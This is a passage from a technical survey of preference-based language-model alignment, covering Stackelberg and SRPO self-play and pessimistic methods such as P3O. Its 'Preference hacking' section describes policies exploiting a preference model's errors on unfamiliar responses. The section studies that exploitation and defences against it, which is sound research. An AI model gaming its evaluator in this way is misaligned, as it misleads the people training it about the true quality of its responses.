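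A reward model scores each response by itself, so ranking ten candidates takes ten evaluations, whereas comparing every pair with a preference model takes 45. Swamy and colleagues also note that each prompt needs at least two samples during training. But Munos and colleagues point out that a preference model can be reused. With unlimited data and an accurate model, P(y ≻ y′) does not depend on which policy produced the training pairs, so developers can keep the model between rounds and add new comparisons to its training data.

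The equilibrium may be a mixture however small β becomes. This is useful if the mixture reflects a real division among users, but a drawback if an application needs consistent answers. The mixture also doesn't show which user would prefer which response. Horwitz and colleagues raise the related objection that an average win rate does not distinguish a response that many people love and many hate from one that nearly everyone finds acceptable. They replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, and their method still needs only one policy for self-play. They report better safety results with no statistically significant fall in the preference win rate.

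### Answering a response with a better one

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* changes the order of moves. A leader policy π first gives a response y. A follower policy ω then sees both the prompt and y, and gives its own response y′. The objective is

max over π, min over ω of the average of P(y ≻ y′) + β_F·KL(ω, ω_ref) − β_L·KL(π, π_ref),

where each player has its own reference policy and penalty weight. The equilibrium is unique if both weights are positive and both reference policies can produce every response.

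Without penalties, the follower in the cyclic example replies to y₁ with y₃, to y₂ with y₁ and to y₃ with y₂. The leader loses two thirds of the time whatever it chooses, so any choice is optimal. If one type of annotator is more common than the others, the leader always gives that type's favourite, since it is the hardest response to beat. After training, the follower can also help a user find their favourite of the three responses. Two draws from the uniform mixture include the favourite 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. If the follower keeps replying to the latest response instead, the figures are 67% and 100%.

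Experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B used a learned preference model to compare responses. The leader won 50.3% of comparisons against Nash-MD and 61.3% against a reward-based method. The follower, which revises the leader's responses, won 59.4% against Nash-MD and 60.5% against the leader. Revising requires generating a second response. In a larger test starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 35.0% for the leader, 44.6% for the follower, and 33.4% for a DPO model trained from the same starting point. But on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions, the follower scored 61.9%, compared with 71.7% for the leader and 75.2% for the DPO model.

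Choi and colleagues (2024) had proposed nearly the same game in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (SRPO). A generating policy writes a response and an improving policy tries to write a better one. With equal penalty weights, the objective matches the Stackelberg one, but SRPO solves it from a fixed dataset without sampling. The improving policy's best response is proportional to ω_ref(y′ | y)·exp(P(y′ ≻ y)/β). Taking logarithms, and using the fact that y ties with itself, gives

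P(y′ ≻ y) − 1/2 = β·log(ω(y′ | y)/ω_ref(y′ | y)) − β·log(ω(y | y)/ω_ref(y | y)).

The normalising sum cancels as it does in DPO. Recorded comparisons estimate the left-hand side, so ordinary supervised training can fit ω, and a similar formula gives the generating policy. On XSum, a news-summarisation dataset outside the training distribution, SRPO reached a 90% win rate against human-written summaries after five revisions, 15% ahead of DPO. The comparison includes the benefit of revising, which DPO does not train a model to do.

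### Preference hacking

Like a reward model, a preference model can be wrong about unfamiliar responses, and a policy can exploit its errors. The obvious remedy is to consider every preference function that fits the data about equally well, and choose the policy with the best worst-case win rate over all these functions and all opponents. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* that this remedy can fail.

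In their example, annotators always prefer y₁ to y₂ but have never compared y₃ with either. Suppose the policy gives y₁ with probability q and y₃ otherwise, and there is no KL penalty. In one bad case, the opponent always gives y₃ and y₃ always beats y₁, so the policy wins (1 − q)/2 of the time. In another, the opponent always gives y₁ and y₁ always beats y₃, so the policy wins q/2 of the time. Choosing q = 1/2 guarantees the highest win rate across these two cases, 1/4, so pessimism leads the policy to give the unknown response y₃ half the time.

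In the policy game, the opponent can also give the unknown response, so the policy must guard against the chance that this response is excellent. Pessimism about rewards had the opposite effect when the baseline never gave the unknown response.

Gupta and colleagues therefore restrict the opponent to policies that the data cover. In the example, it can then use only y₁ and y₂, and always answering y₁ guarantees a win rate of at least 1/2. In general, their policy's true win rate against any covered policy is at least

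1/2 − 2√(Cε).

Here ε limits the average disagreement between plausible preference functions on the data, and C limits how much larger that disagreement can be on a covered policy's responses. With C = 4, a guaranteed win rate of 40% requires ε to be about 0.0006 or less. The set of plausible functions must also contain the annotators' true preferences. A set of only Bradley–Terry models would fail this condition in the cyclic example, as the pessimistic reward player did.

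Gupta and colleagues' practical algorithm, P3O, updates the preference model to lower the current policy's win rate and penalizes departures from the original fit. The opponent is a moving average of past policies. The basic version replaces the restriction on the opponent with only a KL penalty towards π_ref, so the theorem does not carry over directly. They also test PRPO, a version that uses a reward model and is therefore again a game between a reward and a policy.

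With Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge, both methods improved quickly on summarisation and a helpful-assistant task, and further training did not lower their quality. DPO and a standard reinforcement-learning method needed a strong KL penalty to avoid overoptimisation, and they levelled off at a lower quality. A Nash method without pessimism reached a similar win rate on the assistant task, but its responses were much longer and more idiosyncratic. PRPO's success suggests that much of the benefit on these tasks came from pessimism, which does not require giving up the reward.
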